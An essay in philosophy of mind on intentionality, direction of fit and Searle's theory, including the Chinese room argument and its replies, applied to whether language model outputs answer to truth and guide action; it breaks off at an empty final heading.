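# Intentionality and the Norms of Thought: Whether Outputs That Answer to Truth and Guide Action Require Mental States

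## What it is for a thought to answer to the world

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain is about Madrid and Spain, but the city itself is not about anything. Hopes, fears, memories and intentions have this property, and so do sentences, maps and portraits. Many things with this property also have a standard of success. The belief is true if Madrid is the capital and false otherwise, and an intention to fly there on Friday is fulfilled if the person carries it out. John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind, held that beliefs and intentions have such standards because they are states of a mind directed at the world, and that sentences only derive theirs from such states. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now produce true and false sentences in enormous numbers, and people act on what they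 read. Philosophers disagree about whether a model believes or intends anything, and about whether it has to for its sentences to answer to truth and guide action.

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *intendo*, meaning to point or aim at, and has no special tie to intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention to fly to Madrid plays a distinctive part in bringing about an action, but beliefs, hopes, loves and hates are about something too.

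### Brentano's thesis and its repair

Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Borrowing a term from the medieval Scholastics, he wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object. Whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever desires wants something. He added that no physical phenomenon has this feature, so intentionality can define the mental. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, divides this thesis into two claims. The first is that every mental state is about something. Pains and itches are the usual apparent counterexamples, although a defender can reply that people feel a pain in some part of the body and that the pain is about that part. The second claim, which is the one that bears on language models, is that only mental states are about things. As stated, it looks false, since words, maps and petrol gauges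 are about things without being states of anyone's mind.

Brentano's defenders repair his thesis by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A thing has *original* intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic, if it is about something independently of anyone's interpretation. It has *derived* intentionality if it is about something because minds use or interpret it that way. A signpost points to Madrid because people put it up for that purpose and drivers read it so. On the repaired thesis, only mental states have original intentionality, and everything else that is about something gets its aboutness from them. Searle holds a view of this kind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he grounds linguistic meaning in the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

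The British philosopher Paul Grice gave a well-known account of how words might get their meaning from minds. In Speaks's summary, what a speaker means by an utterance (*speaker meaning*) depends on the belief she intends her audience to form by recognising that intention. What an expression means in a community then depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use language to think, without an audience in mind, and that much ordinary talk seems not to involve such elaborate intentions.

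In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) use a vending machine to show how far a derived standard depends on the users. A machine built in the United States accepts quarters, and if it accepts a metal slug, it has made a mistake, at least in a manner of speaking. If its owners move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and dimensions as quarters, then accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, only what its owners want from it. On the approach that Dennett and Haugeland find most promising, mental representations don't have original intentionality any more than the machine's states do.

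A separate question is whether original intentionality, if it exists, has an explanation. Many readers think Brentano held that it has none. Most recent philosophers think it must have one, and Speaks quotes Jerry Fodor to express their view: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

### Content and direction of fit

The *propositional content* of a state or sentence is what it represents as being so. In the report "The geographer believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain", the clause after "that" gives the content of the belief. Two contents can differ even when they concern the same thing. Cervantes died in Madrid, yet someone can believe that Madrid is the capital without believing that the city where Cervantes died is the capital. A state can also have content when what it represents does not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton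 diamond although none exists. Beliefs can be false only because they keep their content when the facts are otherwise.

Different kinds of state can have the same content. A geographer believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and a king resolves that it shall be. If another city is the capital, the geographer should change her mind, while the king should move the capital to Madrid. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit* and usually explain it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, and he can't correct it by changing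 the word on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word.

Searle named this contrast "direction of fit" in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a study of the things people do in speaking. The detective's list has a word-to-world direction, as statements and descriptions do, and the shopper's list has a world-to-word direction, as orders and promises do. Mental states divide in the same way. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match an intention or a desire. Searle later used the term *conditions of satisfaction* for what must be the case for a belief to be true, an intention to be carried out or a desire to be fulfilled.

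Searle also separates the content of an utterance from its force, meaning whether the speaker asserts it, orders it or promises it. A speaker who asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain expresses the belief that it is, and one who promises to go there expresses an intention to go. Even a liar expresses a belief, though she does not have it. This is why "I state that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but I don't believe it" sounds odd, although its two halves do not contradict each other.

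### Three senses of "normative"

These explanations all depend on the phrase "supposed to". In both a false forecast and a frustrated wish, the content doesn't match what happens, and the two differ only in whether the content or the events are at fault. So some standard applies, and philosophers call it normative, which can mean at least three things.

To say that something answers to the world can mean that it has a *correctness condition*, a statement of when it counts as correct. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is correct if Madrid is the capital of Spain and incorrect otherwise. Such a condition separates true sentences from false ones, and it need not include any claim about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether correctness implies an "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) surveys the debate. Sceptics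 hold that "correct" can be used without implying an obligation, and that it is used this way when applied to semantic correctness.

"Normative" can also mean that someone is under a *prescriptive norm*, a standard for what a person ought to do, think or intend. For example, a publisher's contract may require an author to check every capital city in a textbook. Philosophers commonly hold that such norms make sense only where the person could either comply or fail to comply. Some norms are also *constitutive*, meaning that a thing must be subject to them to be the kind of thing it is. Nobody can play ice hockey, for instance, unless the rule against spearing is in force. If truth is a constitutive norm of belief, a state that is not required to be true is not a belief.

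Finally, it can mean that someone *treats herself as bound* by a norm. A driver who missed the sign is bound by the speed limit without treating herself as bound, while a driver who keeps to a limit that the council has abolished treats himself as bound by a norm that no longer exists. The geographer treats herself as bound when she hears that she has got a capital wrong, looks it up and withdraws the claim.

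### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers first train it to predict text. They split the training text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After enough training, a network that receives "Madrid is the capital of" puts most of its probability on "Spain". To generate text, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network on the extended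 sequence.

At this stage the model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on example conversations and then on rewards. In reward training the model generates answers, which are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may reflect people's rankings of rival answers, often through a second network trained to predict those rankings. In mathematics and programming they may come from an automatic check that the result is right. Although training begins with predicting text, Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that the trained model only predicts text. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Rejecting it does not establish what else the model does.

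### One sentence from four sources

Suppose a geographer says "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a parrot repeats it, a printer sets it in an atlas and a language model generates it. Suppose also that Spain moved its capital to Seville last month, and ask which of them would be to blame for the error.

The geographer's sentence is true now. After the move it would be false, and the error would be hers, because she would have a false belief and people could ask her why she said it. Her belief also guides what she does. If she needs a Spanish ministry, she goes to Madrid, and her listeners may do the same, relying on what she said.

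The parrot may not have produced a sentence at all, though its words are true if taken as English. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes a view on which a sound is a word only if the intentions of a speaker or a community have given it a meaning. On that view, since the parrot has no such intentions, any meaning must come from the people around it. After the move to Seville, the parrot would not be mistaken about Spain, because it never had a view about Spain. A visitor who overheard it might still take the train to Madrid, but the parrot itself will do nothing different because of what the words mean.

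The sentence in the atlas is true, and it is as clear a case of derived meaning as any. If it were false, the cartographer, the editor or the printer would have made the error, or nobody would have if the capital had moved after the book went to press. Like the detective's record, the sentence should be reworded when it doesn't match the facts. Readers use it to plan journeys, but the atlas itself doesn't act on it.

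A reader can check the model's sentence and rely on it, as with the sentence in the atlas, but even its meaning is disputed. Millière and Buckner report that Bender and Koller deny that such outputs are genuinely meaningful, because training on text alone supplies no connection between words and world, while Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the word "Madrid" could still refer to Madrid through the chain of human uses behind the training text. If the sentence is false, it is even harder to say whose error it is. The people who wrote the training text may have written truly at the time, and the developers neither composed the sentence nor checked it. A model can also generate a falsehood that no human ever wrote. The error might still fall to the developers, who are generally responsible for their product, or to the user, for trusting it. It might also be the model's own, or nobody's. If someone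 points the error out, the model will probably generate an apology and a corrected sentence. The geographer's apology would show that she treats herself as bound by a norm. It is disputed whether the model's apology shows the same or only reproduces the form of an apology.

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" can affect the model's behavior as well as a reader's. The software feeds each new token back into the network, so the sentence affects what the model generates next, and a model with access to a booking service may go on to buy the ticket to Madrid. Nothing similar happens with the parrot or the atlas. In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland imagined a forerunner, an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with somebody, but the natural response is that the system is still just a tool and that its answers get whatever meaning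 they have from our use of them. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but add that it is not really an argument.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out as an argument, the case for putting the model with the atlas and not with the geographer runs:

1. Thought is answerable to truth and guides action.
2. Only genuine mental states have such standards in their own right.
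3. Language models have no such states.
4. So their outputs lack the structure of thought.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in their own right". The sentence in the atlas has a correctness condition and guides travellers. On this argument, the same can be true of the model's sentence, but any standard that applies to the model comes from people's use of words. Searle accepts the second and third premises.

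Hardly anyone rejects the first premise outright, but philosophers who think truth is just a property of some beliefs, and not a norm for belief, accept it only in a thin sense. For them, "answerable" means that thoughts have correctness conditions, and this doesn't imply any "ought".

Philosophers reject the second premise for different reasons. Robert Brandom and others trace the standards to a social practice in which people take on *commitments*, standings that others can ask them to justify. Ruth Millikan and others trace them to *proper functions*. A thing's proper function is what it is for, as fixed by the effects for which it or its ancestors were selected. On that view, a state in a frog's brain can misrepresent a bee as a fly because of what selection shaped the state to detect, and a trained network might have states with functions too. Dennett rejects the premise because he thinks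 nothing has original intentionality. Rejecting the premise does not by itself support the case for language models, because a philosopher who thinks that standards come from commitments may also think that a language model cannot undertake any.

Interpretationists deny the third premise. They hold that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can best explain by attributing beliefs to it. On this view, a model might have beliefs, and experiments on models bear directly on whether it does. Some function theorists also deny the premise, arguing that reward training selects a model's internal states for tracking facts about the world.

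A last group does not dispute the premises but questions whether the conclusion follows from them. If a sentence can inherit its meaning from a public language, the model's sentence about Madrid may be true and fit to act on even though nobody meant anything by it. The conclusion then follows only if "the structure of thought" requires more than being true and fit to act on.

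## Searle on how mental states set their own standards

Searle's reasons for the second premise come from his theory of what a mental state is. He set out most of it in *Intentionality* (1983) and extended it to decisions and reasons in *Rationality in Action* (2001). In *What is Language* (2006), he asked how creatures with minds but no language could develop one. Searle had worked on speech before he turned to the mind, and he often explains beliefs and intentions by comparing them with statements and promises. As Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception*, Searle uses the comparison only as a teaching device, because readers already know how speech works.

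### Mode and content

Searle writes the structure of a speech act as F(p), where F is its force and p is its propositional content. Mental states have a matching structure, S(p), where S is the *psychological mode*, the kind of state. A farmer who believes that it is raining is in the state Bel(it is raining), and a farmer who wants it to rain is in the state Des(it is raining). Some states have only an object instead of a whole proposition, such as Hate(Harry), an example from *378G Week 3 Searle Ch. 2 The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of university notes on *Rationality in Action*.

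A state's content and mode together determine its conditions of satisfaction. The content is what has to be so, which for both farmers is that it is raining. The mode determines the direction of fit, so if the sky is clear, only the farmer who believes that it is raining is mistaken. Searle tests whether a state has the same direction of fit as a belief by asking whether it makes sense to call the state true or false. A few states have no direction of fit of their own. A man who is sorry that he insulted a friend takes it for granted that he did, although his sorrow involves two states that do have a direction, a belief that he insulted her and a wish that he hadn't.

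Searle notes in *Intentionality* that "conditions of satisfaction" can mean either a requirement or the thing required. The farmer's belief requires that it be raining, whether or not it is. The thing required is the rain, which is present only if the belief is true.

English speakers give the words "It is raining" the requirement that it be raining, but on Searle's theory nobody has to give that requirement to the belief. A belief just is a content in a certain mode, so without the requirement it would be a different belief or no belief at all. This is what Searle means by calling the intentionality of mental states intrinsic.

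### An intention has to cause what it represents

A belief that it is raining is true however the rain came about, but whether an intention is carried out depends partly on how the intended result comes about. Suppose a woman at an auction intends to raise her arm for the next lot, but at that moment her neighbour lifts it for her as a joke. Her arm has gone up when she intended, but she hasn't carried out her intention. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, quotes a similar case from Searle: someone who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas, and does, has not performed an intentional action of weighing 160 pounds.

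Searle concludes that an intention must itself figure in its own conditions of satisfaction. He distinguishes a *prior intention*, which a person forms before acting, from an *intention in action*, which she has while acting. The nearest ordinary word for the latter is "trying". For raising an arm, he gives them these contents:

- Prior intention: I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise my arm.
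- Intention in action: my arm goes up, and this intention in action causes my arm to go up.

In each formula, "this" refers to the intention whose content it helps to state, so Searle calls intentions *causally self-referential*. He holds that an action consists of an intention in action together with the bodily movement it causes. McDowell (2011) illustrates the sequence with a woman on a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. When she sees the green light, her prior intention begins to produce intentions in action, whose objects are the limb movements that will take her across.

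The formulas also help with what philosophers call a *deviant causal chain*. Suppose nobody touches the bidder, but the thought of what she is about to spend makes her so nervous that her arm jerks upward. Her intention has caused her arm to go up, but she hasn't carried it out. On Searle's analysis, this is because her prior intention required her to raise her arm, which means that her trying had to cause the movement, and a spasm involves no trying.

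A causal chain can also go wrong at a later stage. If the bidder's arm is paralysed and her neighbour sees her straining and lifts it, her trying has caused her arm to go up, but only through the neighbour's decision. Searle excludes such cases by adding that the content of the intention must stay effective throughout the chain, and that the chain must be regular enough for people to plan on it. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can specify "the right way" without relying on the notion of intentional action, which is what they set out to explain.

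In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) challenges Searle's account by noting that people distinguish a robot's raising its arm from its arm's going up because somebody lifted it, just as they do with a human being. Hauser argues that either robots have intentions or intention isn't what separates acts from mere movements, and that robots act in both cases. Searle could reply that a robot "raises its arm" only in the sense in which a vending machine "makes a mistake". That reply may be right, but the formulas don't support it, because they specify what an intention must cause if there is one without settling which things have intentions.

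For Searle, an intention also guides a person without compelling her. He describes three gaps: between weighing reasons and deciding, between deciding and trying, and between starting a long task and finishing it. Someone who has decided to write a book can fail to begin, or give up halfway. Tuomela (2002), reviewing *Rationality in Action*, thinks Searle overstates the point. In Tuomela's view, when a person acts as she decided, her motives, including the intention, were a sufficient cause of that particular action, even if no general law connects such motives with such acts. But he agrees that weakness of will is possible. A person can therefore fall short of her own intention even when circumstances do not prevent her from carrying it out.

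### The Network and the Background

An intentional state has conditions of satisfaction only relative to a vast range of other intentional states. A man who intends to run for president of the United States has to believe that the country holds elections and that candidates need votes, and he has to want people to vote for him. If he had no attitudes of this kind, nothing he did could count as carrying out that intention. Searle calls these surrounding states the *Network*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this dependence as a form of holism.

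If we trace the Network far enough, we reach things that are hard to describe as beliefs. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines ordering a steak with fried potatoes in a restaurant. He takes it for granted that the staff won't deliver the meal to his house or encase the steak in concrete. His words don't rule these things out, and he has never considered them. He attributes such understanding to the *Background*, a set of abilities, habits and dispositions that don't represent anything. Without the Background, no mental state would have definite conditions of satisfaction.

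Searle doesn't treat the Background as a stock of unconscious beliefs or rules, because a person needs some ability to apply a belief or a rule, and if that ability consisted of further rules, she would need another ability to apply those. In *Intentionality* he gives the example of learning to ski. A beginner follows instructions, such as to keep her weight on the downhill ski. He thinks an expert no longer needs the instructions, and so isn't just following them faster or unconsciously.

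Searle identifies these abilities with capacities of the brain. Ratcliffe, in *Realism, Biologism and 'The Background'*, objects that Searle's arguments for the Background do not support this further claim. The objection seems correct. The regress shows that following rules must rest on something other than more rules, but it doesn't show what that something has to be made of.

### Perception, action and the biology of the brain

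Searle connects intentionality with the physical world in two ways. The first is through perception and intentional action, which he takes to be the basic intentional states and whose content, he holds, includes a causal relation to their objects. If a woman sees that a cat is on the mat, the content of her visual experience is that the cat is on the mat and that its being there is causing this experience. If a hologram produced the experience while a real cat happened to be sitting behind it, she would not be seeing that cat, even though there was a cat where there seemed to be one.

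In perception, the experience has to fit the world and be caused by it. Action reverses both directions, so the world has to come to fit the intention, and the intention has to cause the change. Memory works like perception. Belief and desire have a direction of fit but no such causal requirement, since a historian's belief about Caesar can be true whatever caused it and any rain will fulfil a desire for rain. Searle therefore regards belief and desire as weaker forms of the basic cases, with desire being something like intention without the causal requirement.

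Searle also connects intentionality to biology. He holds that brain processes cause intentional states, which are themselves features of the brain. He compares them with the liquidity of water, which the behaviour of the molecules causes but which is only a feature the molecules have together. On this view intentionality is as natural as digestion. Searle doesn't claim that only neurons could produce it, but he holds that anything else that did would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. A philosopher could accept his account of perception and action but reject this claim, by holding that suitable causal links to its surroundings are enough for a system to have intentionality.

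In *What is Language*, Searle imagines early humans who perceive, remember, believe and intend but have no language. He says that a creature with intentional states must be able to recognise when those states are satisfied. A thirsty animal that could not tell drinking from not drinking would have no way to end its search for water. Because Searle attributes beliefs to animals and infants, he needs "recognise" to mean only that the creature registers whether a state is satisfied and changes its behaviour accordingly, as a dog does when it digs for a bone in the wrong place and then moves to another spot. A more demanding reading might require the creature to have the idea of a belief and to understand that beliefs can be false.

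### Meaning something by "It is raining"

Searle uses mental states to explain how sounds come to have conditions of satisfaction. A woman might say "It is raining" to test a microphone, and later say it at the window to tell her husband about the weather. She makes the same sounds both times. Each time, she also intends to make them, and that intention is satisfied if it causes her to do so.

At the window she also intends the utterance to have a condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining, with the direction of fit that statements have. Her intention to speak required the utterance, so the utterance is already a condition of satisfaction. Searle describes giving it a condition of its own as imposing conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction.

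If the drops on the window come from a garden sprinkler, she still meant that it is raining, because what she meant depends on her intentions, but what she said is false because it isn't raining. A liar also puts forward his words as true only if it is raining, while believing that it isn't. During the microphone test she set no such condition on her words, so a dry day would not have made her wrong.

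This account differs from Grice's, which explains speaker meaning by the effect a speaker intends to have on an audience. Searle separates meaning something from communicating it. A speaker means that it is raining by imposing the condition, and she communicates it if her hearer recognises that she has done so. Someone writing in a diary nobody else will read can therefore mean what she writes, so Searle's account avoids a standard objection to Grice's.

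So far the account might apply to any sound or gesture. In *Intentionality*, Searle describes a soldier who raises his arm to signal to a comrade on another hill that the enemy has retreated. The signal works because they agreed on it beforehand. Language makes such arrangements permanent and public. Searle's formula for institutions is "X counts as Y in context C": a piece of paper counts as twenty dollars in Canada, and certain sounds count as an English sentence meaning that it is snowing. Unlike a screwdriver, which turns screws because of its shape, a word can do its job only because people collectively accept that it has that job. Its meaning depends on their attitudes, but an individual can still be plainly wrong about it, for example by thinking that *rouge* is French for "green".

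Searle can therefore allow that a sentence from a language model has a meaning in English, but he denies that the model means anything by it. To mean something by the sentence, the model would need an intention to impose a condition on the words, and that intention would be a mental state that already had conditions of satisfaction.

### Commitment and the constraints of reason

In *What is Language*, Searle argues that anyone who deliberately uses a conventional device to say that something is so takes on a commitment to its truth, and that this commitment goes beyond what believing it involves. A woman who privately believes that it is raining is mistaken if it isn't, but nobody has relied on her. If she tells her husband and he cancels a picnic, he can ask how she knew, and he can blame her if she was careless. Searle understands commitment as combining an undertaking that is hard to reverse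 with an obligation. A promise shows this best, since a person who merely intends to help a friend move house can change her mind more freely than one who has promised to.

Promises also give people what Searle calls *desire-independent reasons*. A person who recognises that she has promised may come to want to keep her word, but then, as Tuomela puts the view, the reason is the ground of the desire. Searle thinks that chimpanzees cannot have such reasons. In *Rationality in Action* he mocks the opposing view by imagining a man who orders a beer, drinks it, and then tells the waiter that he has searched his desires and found none that gives him a reason to pay. On Searle's account, the man created a reason to pay when he ordered.

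In *Rationality in Action*, Searle argues against what he calls the Classical Model, on which people are rational because a separate faculty of reason applies special rules to their beliefs and desires. His argument concerns simple inferences. Suppose a groundsman believes that the match is off if it is raining, and that it is raining. It follows that the match is off. If this inference were valid only because of a rule, another rule would be needed to validate that one, and so on without end. According to the notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, Searle concludes that the contents of the beliefs guarantee the inference, and that anyone who has beliefs, desires and language already has the constraints of rationality. Metapsychology's review of the book adds that, for Searle, being subject to these constraints is constitutive of intentional phenomena, and that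 explanations of what people think and do must therefore use notions such as justification.

The regress argument is effective against the idea that rules alone make inferences valid. It does less to show that particular obligations come with having a mind or a language, and Searle's critics concentrate on these obligations. Searle argues, for example, that language commits people to altruism. If I say that I need help because I am in pain and that you therefore have a reason to help me, the words are general, so I must accept that I have a reason to help you when you are in pain. Tuomela replies that the argument depends on the claim that needs create reasons for other people, and that anyone who accepts this claim does not need the point about language. *Rational action entails rational desire* (2003) goes further and denies that desire-independent reasons are part of the concept of rationality,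 proposing that a theory of rational action should start from rational desire.

In Searle's account, a creature must have beliefs and intentions before it can commit itself, in this public sense, by speaking. Those states are already answerable to the world. Philosophers who hold that thinking itself requires taking on commitments reverse this order.

### What "supposed to fit" amounts to

Much of Searle's theory depends on the idea that a belief is supposed to fit the world. He compares the belief to a shoe that Cinderella buys to fit her foot, and says that matching the world is, so to speak, the belief's responsibility. But a belief can't literally be responsible for anything, and Cinderella's shoe is supposed to fit her foot only because she wants it to.

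Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, shows why we cannot replace the metaphor simply by saying that a believer takes the world as fixed and expects her belief to fit it. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow also expects the world to develop in a way that fits her belief, which sounds like the direction that was meant to be distinctive of desires. The difference between beliefs and desires also cannot lie simply in what people change when there is a mismatch. A man who believes that his front door is green, and finds that it is blue, may prefer to repaint the door, but his belief was still false.

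This leads to the more general objection that Searle assumes what he should explain. He says that a belief can be correct or incorrect because it has conditions of satisfaction, but by these he means a requirement, which is already a standard. The rain that would make a belief true is only weather and doesn't set a standard by itself. Biology doesn't obviously help either. The comparison with liquidity may explain how a brain can have features that single neurons lack, but it doesn't explain how one of those features could be a standard of correctness, since water makes no mistake when it freezes.

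Searle can reply that he never set out to explain intentionality in simpler terms. In *Intentionality* he says that any explanation of it will stay within the circle of intentional concepts. On that view, no one can have a belief without a standard, so the standard does not have to be added later. A state that had nothing to do with whether it is raining would not be a belief that it is raining. He can strengthen the reply with his claim about recognition. The dog that stops digging in the wrong place treats its failure to find the bone as a failure, whether or not anyone describes it that way. "Supposed to" would then refer to a difference that the creature itself registers, and Searle could drop the talk of responsibility. Whether this difference amounts to an "ought" or only to a correctness condition is a question for the wider debate over norms of belief.

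The reply is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, because every theory takes something as basic. However, it weakens the theory's support for the second premise. If having standards is part of what beliefs and intentions are, the theory describes standards that believers have without showing that nothing else could have them. The appeal to recognition adds to this difficulty, because a machine can also detect a mismatch and change what it does. Searle would deny that the machine recognises anything, but to defend this he needs a further argument about what a machine lacks when it only runs a program.

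## Searle's case that running a program is not enough

Searle had already published an argument about what such a machine lacks. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked a view he called *strong AI*, on which a computer with the right program literally understands and believes things, and its program explains how people do so. He had no quarrel with *weak AI*, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His case runs:

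1. Certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce it.
3. So brains do not produce intentionality just by running a program.
4. Anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
5. So nobody could make something with intentionality just by designing a program. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

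Searle takes the first premise to be an empirical fact and calls step 4 a trivial consequence of it. But step 4 is trivial only if "causal powers equal to the brain's" means only the power to produce intentionality. A stronger reading doesn't follow from the first premise, just as the fact that birds fly by flapping their wings doesn't imply that everything that flies must flap. On the trivial reading, step 4 doesn't rule out silicon, so the case against programs rests on premise 2.

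### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained a "script", which was stored information about restaurants.

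Searle imagines carrying out a program by hand. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. Locked in a room, he receives a batch of Chinese writing, and a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes, which is what he means by calling the rules *formal*. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program". They also ask him about stories in English, and he answers in the ordinary way. In time his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's.

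The man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has everything the program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that a computer running it wouldn't understand Chinese either. When the story is about the burned hamburger, the man hands out a Chinese sentence meaning that the customer didn't eat it. His readers can check the sentence against the story, but he has no belief about the customer and means nothing by the symbols. If he handed out the wrong symbols, he would have misapplied the rulebook without being mistaken about the meal.

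The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a more general version of the argument that Searle gave in 1984. Programs are purely *syntactic*, since they specify operations on symbols by form alone. Minds have *semantics*, meaning that their states have content. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, so programs aren't sufficient for minds. The Chinese room is supposed to show that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

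### Four replies

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises all of it and does the calculations in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still does not know that the stories are about restaurants.

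This answer assumes that if something inside a man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Jack Copeland objects that part of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person can't. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his not understanding them doesn't show that no such person exists. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy thinks that Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde doesn't, provided Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

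Searle's second answer is better. The only reason to believe in a Dr. Jekyll is that the room gives good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. He adds that people can describe a stomach as processing information, so a critic who finds understanding wherever a program connects inputs to outputs will find it in digestion. This gives the critics reason to say what else a system needs. But Searle has to prove premise 2, and the room shows only that running the program doesn't make the *operator* understand.

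Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could see a hamburger and pick it up. Searle points out that this concedes thinking isn't only symbol manipulation, because it adds causal relations with the world. He also argues that adding a camera and limbs doesn't help. If the man were inside the robot, some of his Chinese symbols could come from its camera, and some of those he hands out could move its legs. But he wouldn't know this, and he would be doing the same work as before.

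The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought a machine could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. A connection that passes through a man with a rulebook may be the wrong kind, but that doesn't show that every connection is. Fodor seems right about this, although he admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. It is also unclear why the man would have to know where his symbols come from, since no neuron in the visual system knows that it is connected to an eye.

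In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the stories. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close valves until the Chinese answers come out. He finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

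In the original room, Searle could report that he didn't understand, but with the pipes he has only the intuition that plumbing doesn't think. Paul and Patricia Churchland question such intuitions with the example of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Searle's comparison with simulated rain isn't decisive either, because an artificial heart really does pump blood. David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. The pipes were supposed to settle whether understanding depends only on organisation. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out an odd consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, she would go on talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything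 by it.

Finally, the critics combine all these replies and imagine a robot with a simulated brain that, considered as a whole, behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentionality to the robot if we knew nothing else about it. But he thinks that if we found a man inside producing its behaviour by matching meaningless symbols, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. Perhaps we would, but a mechanical explanation of behaviour doesn't usually rule out a mental one. Neurologists can explain why a woman's arm went up at an auction by the firing of her neurons, and she may still have raised it because she wanted to bid. Searle needs a reason to treat the robot differently, and his is that the woman's neurons have the right causal powers.

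### What Searle allows machines to do

Searle denied only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He accepted that machines can think, since he thought human beings are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He treated whether Martians could think with brains made of different stuff as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can occur without chlorophyll. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the sense that a person's brain can also be described as running some program. When critics suggested that engineers might oneday build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality needs, Searle had no objection, except that this abandoned the claim he was attacking.

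These concessions matter for language models. A program on a shelf does nothing, as Daniel Dennett observed, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which one event causes another. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Searle replies that any further causal powers of the hardware are irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on something without them, such as a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. That is a good reason to think that a program doesn't guarantee those powers, but it doesn't show that a given computer lacks them. The 1980 argument therefore can't establish by itself that a model running in a data centre has no intentionality. If it succeeds, it shows that any intentionality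 the model had would not come from the program alone.

In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that something is a computer only relative to an observer who interprets it as one. He thought that even the molecules in a wall have some pattern of movement that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. His critics answer that a computer would have gone through different states if its user had pressed different keys, and that nothing comparable is true of the wall.

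### Thirsty lawns and thermostats

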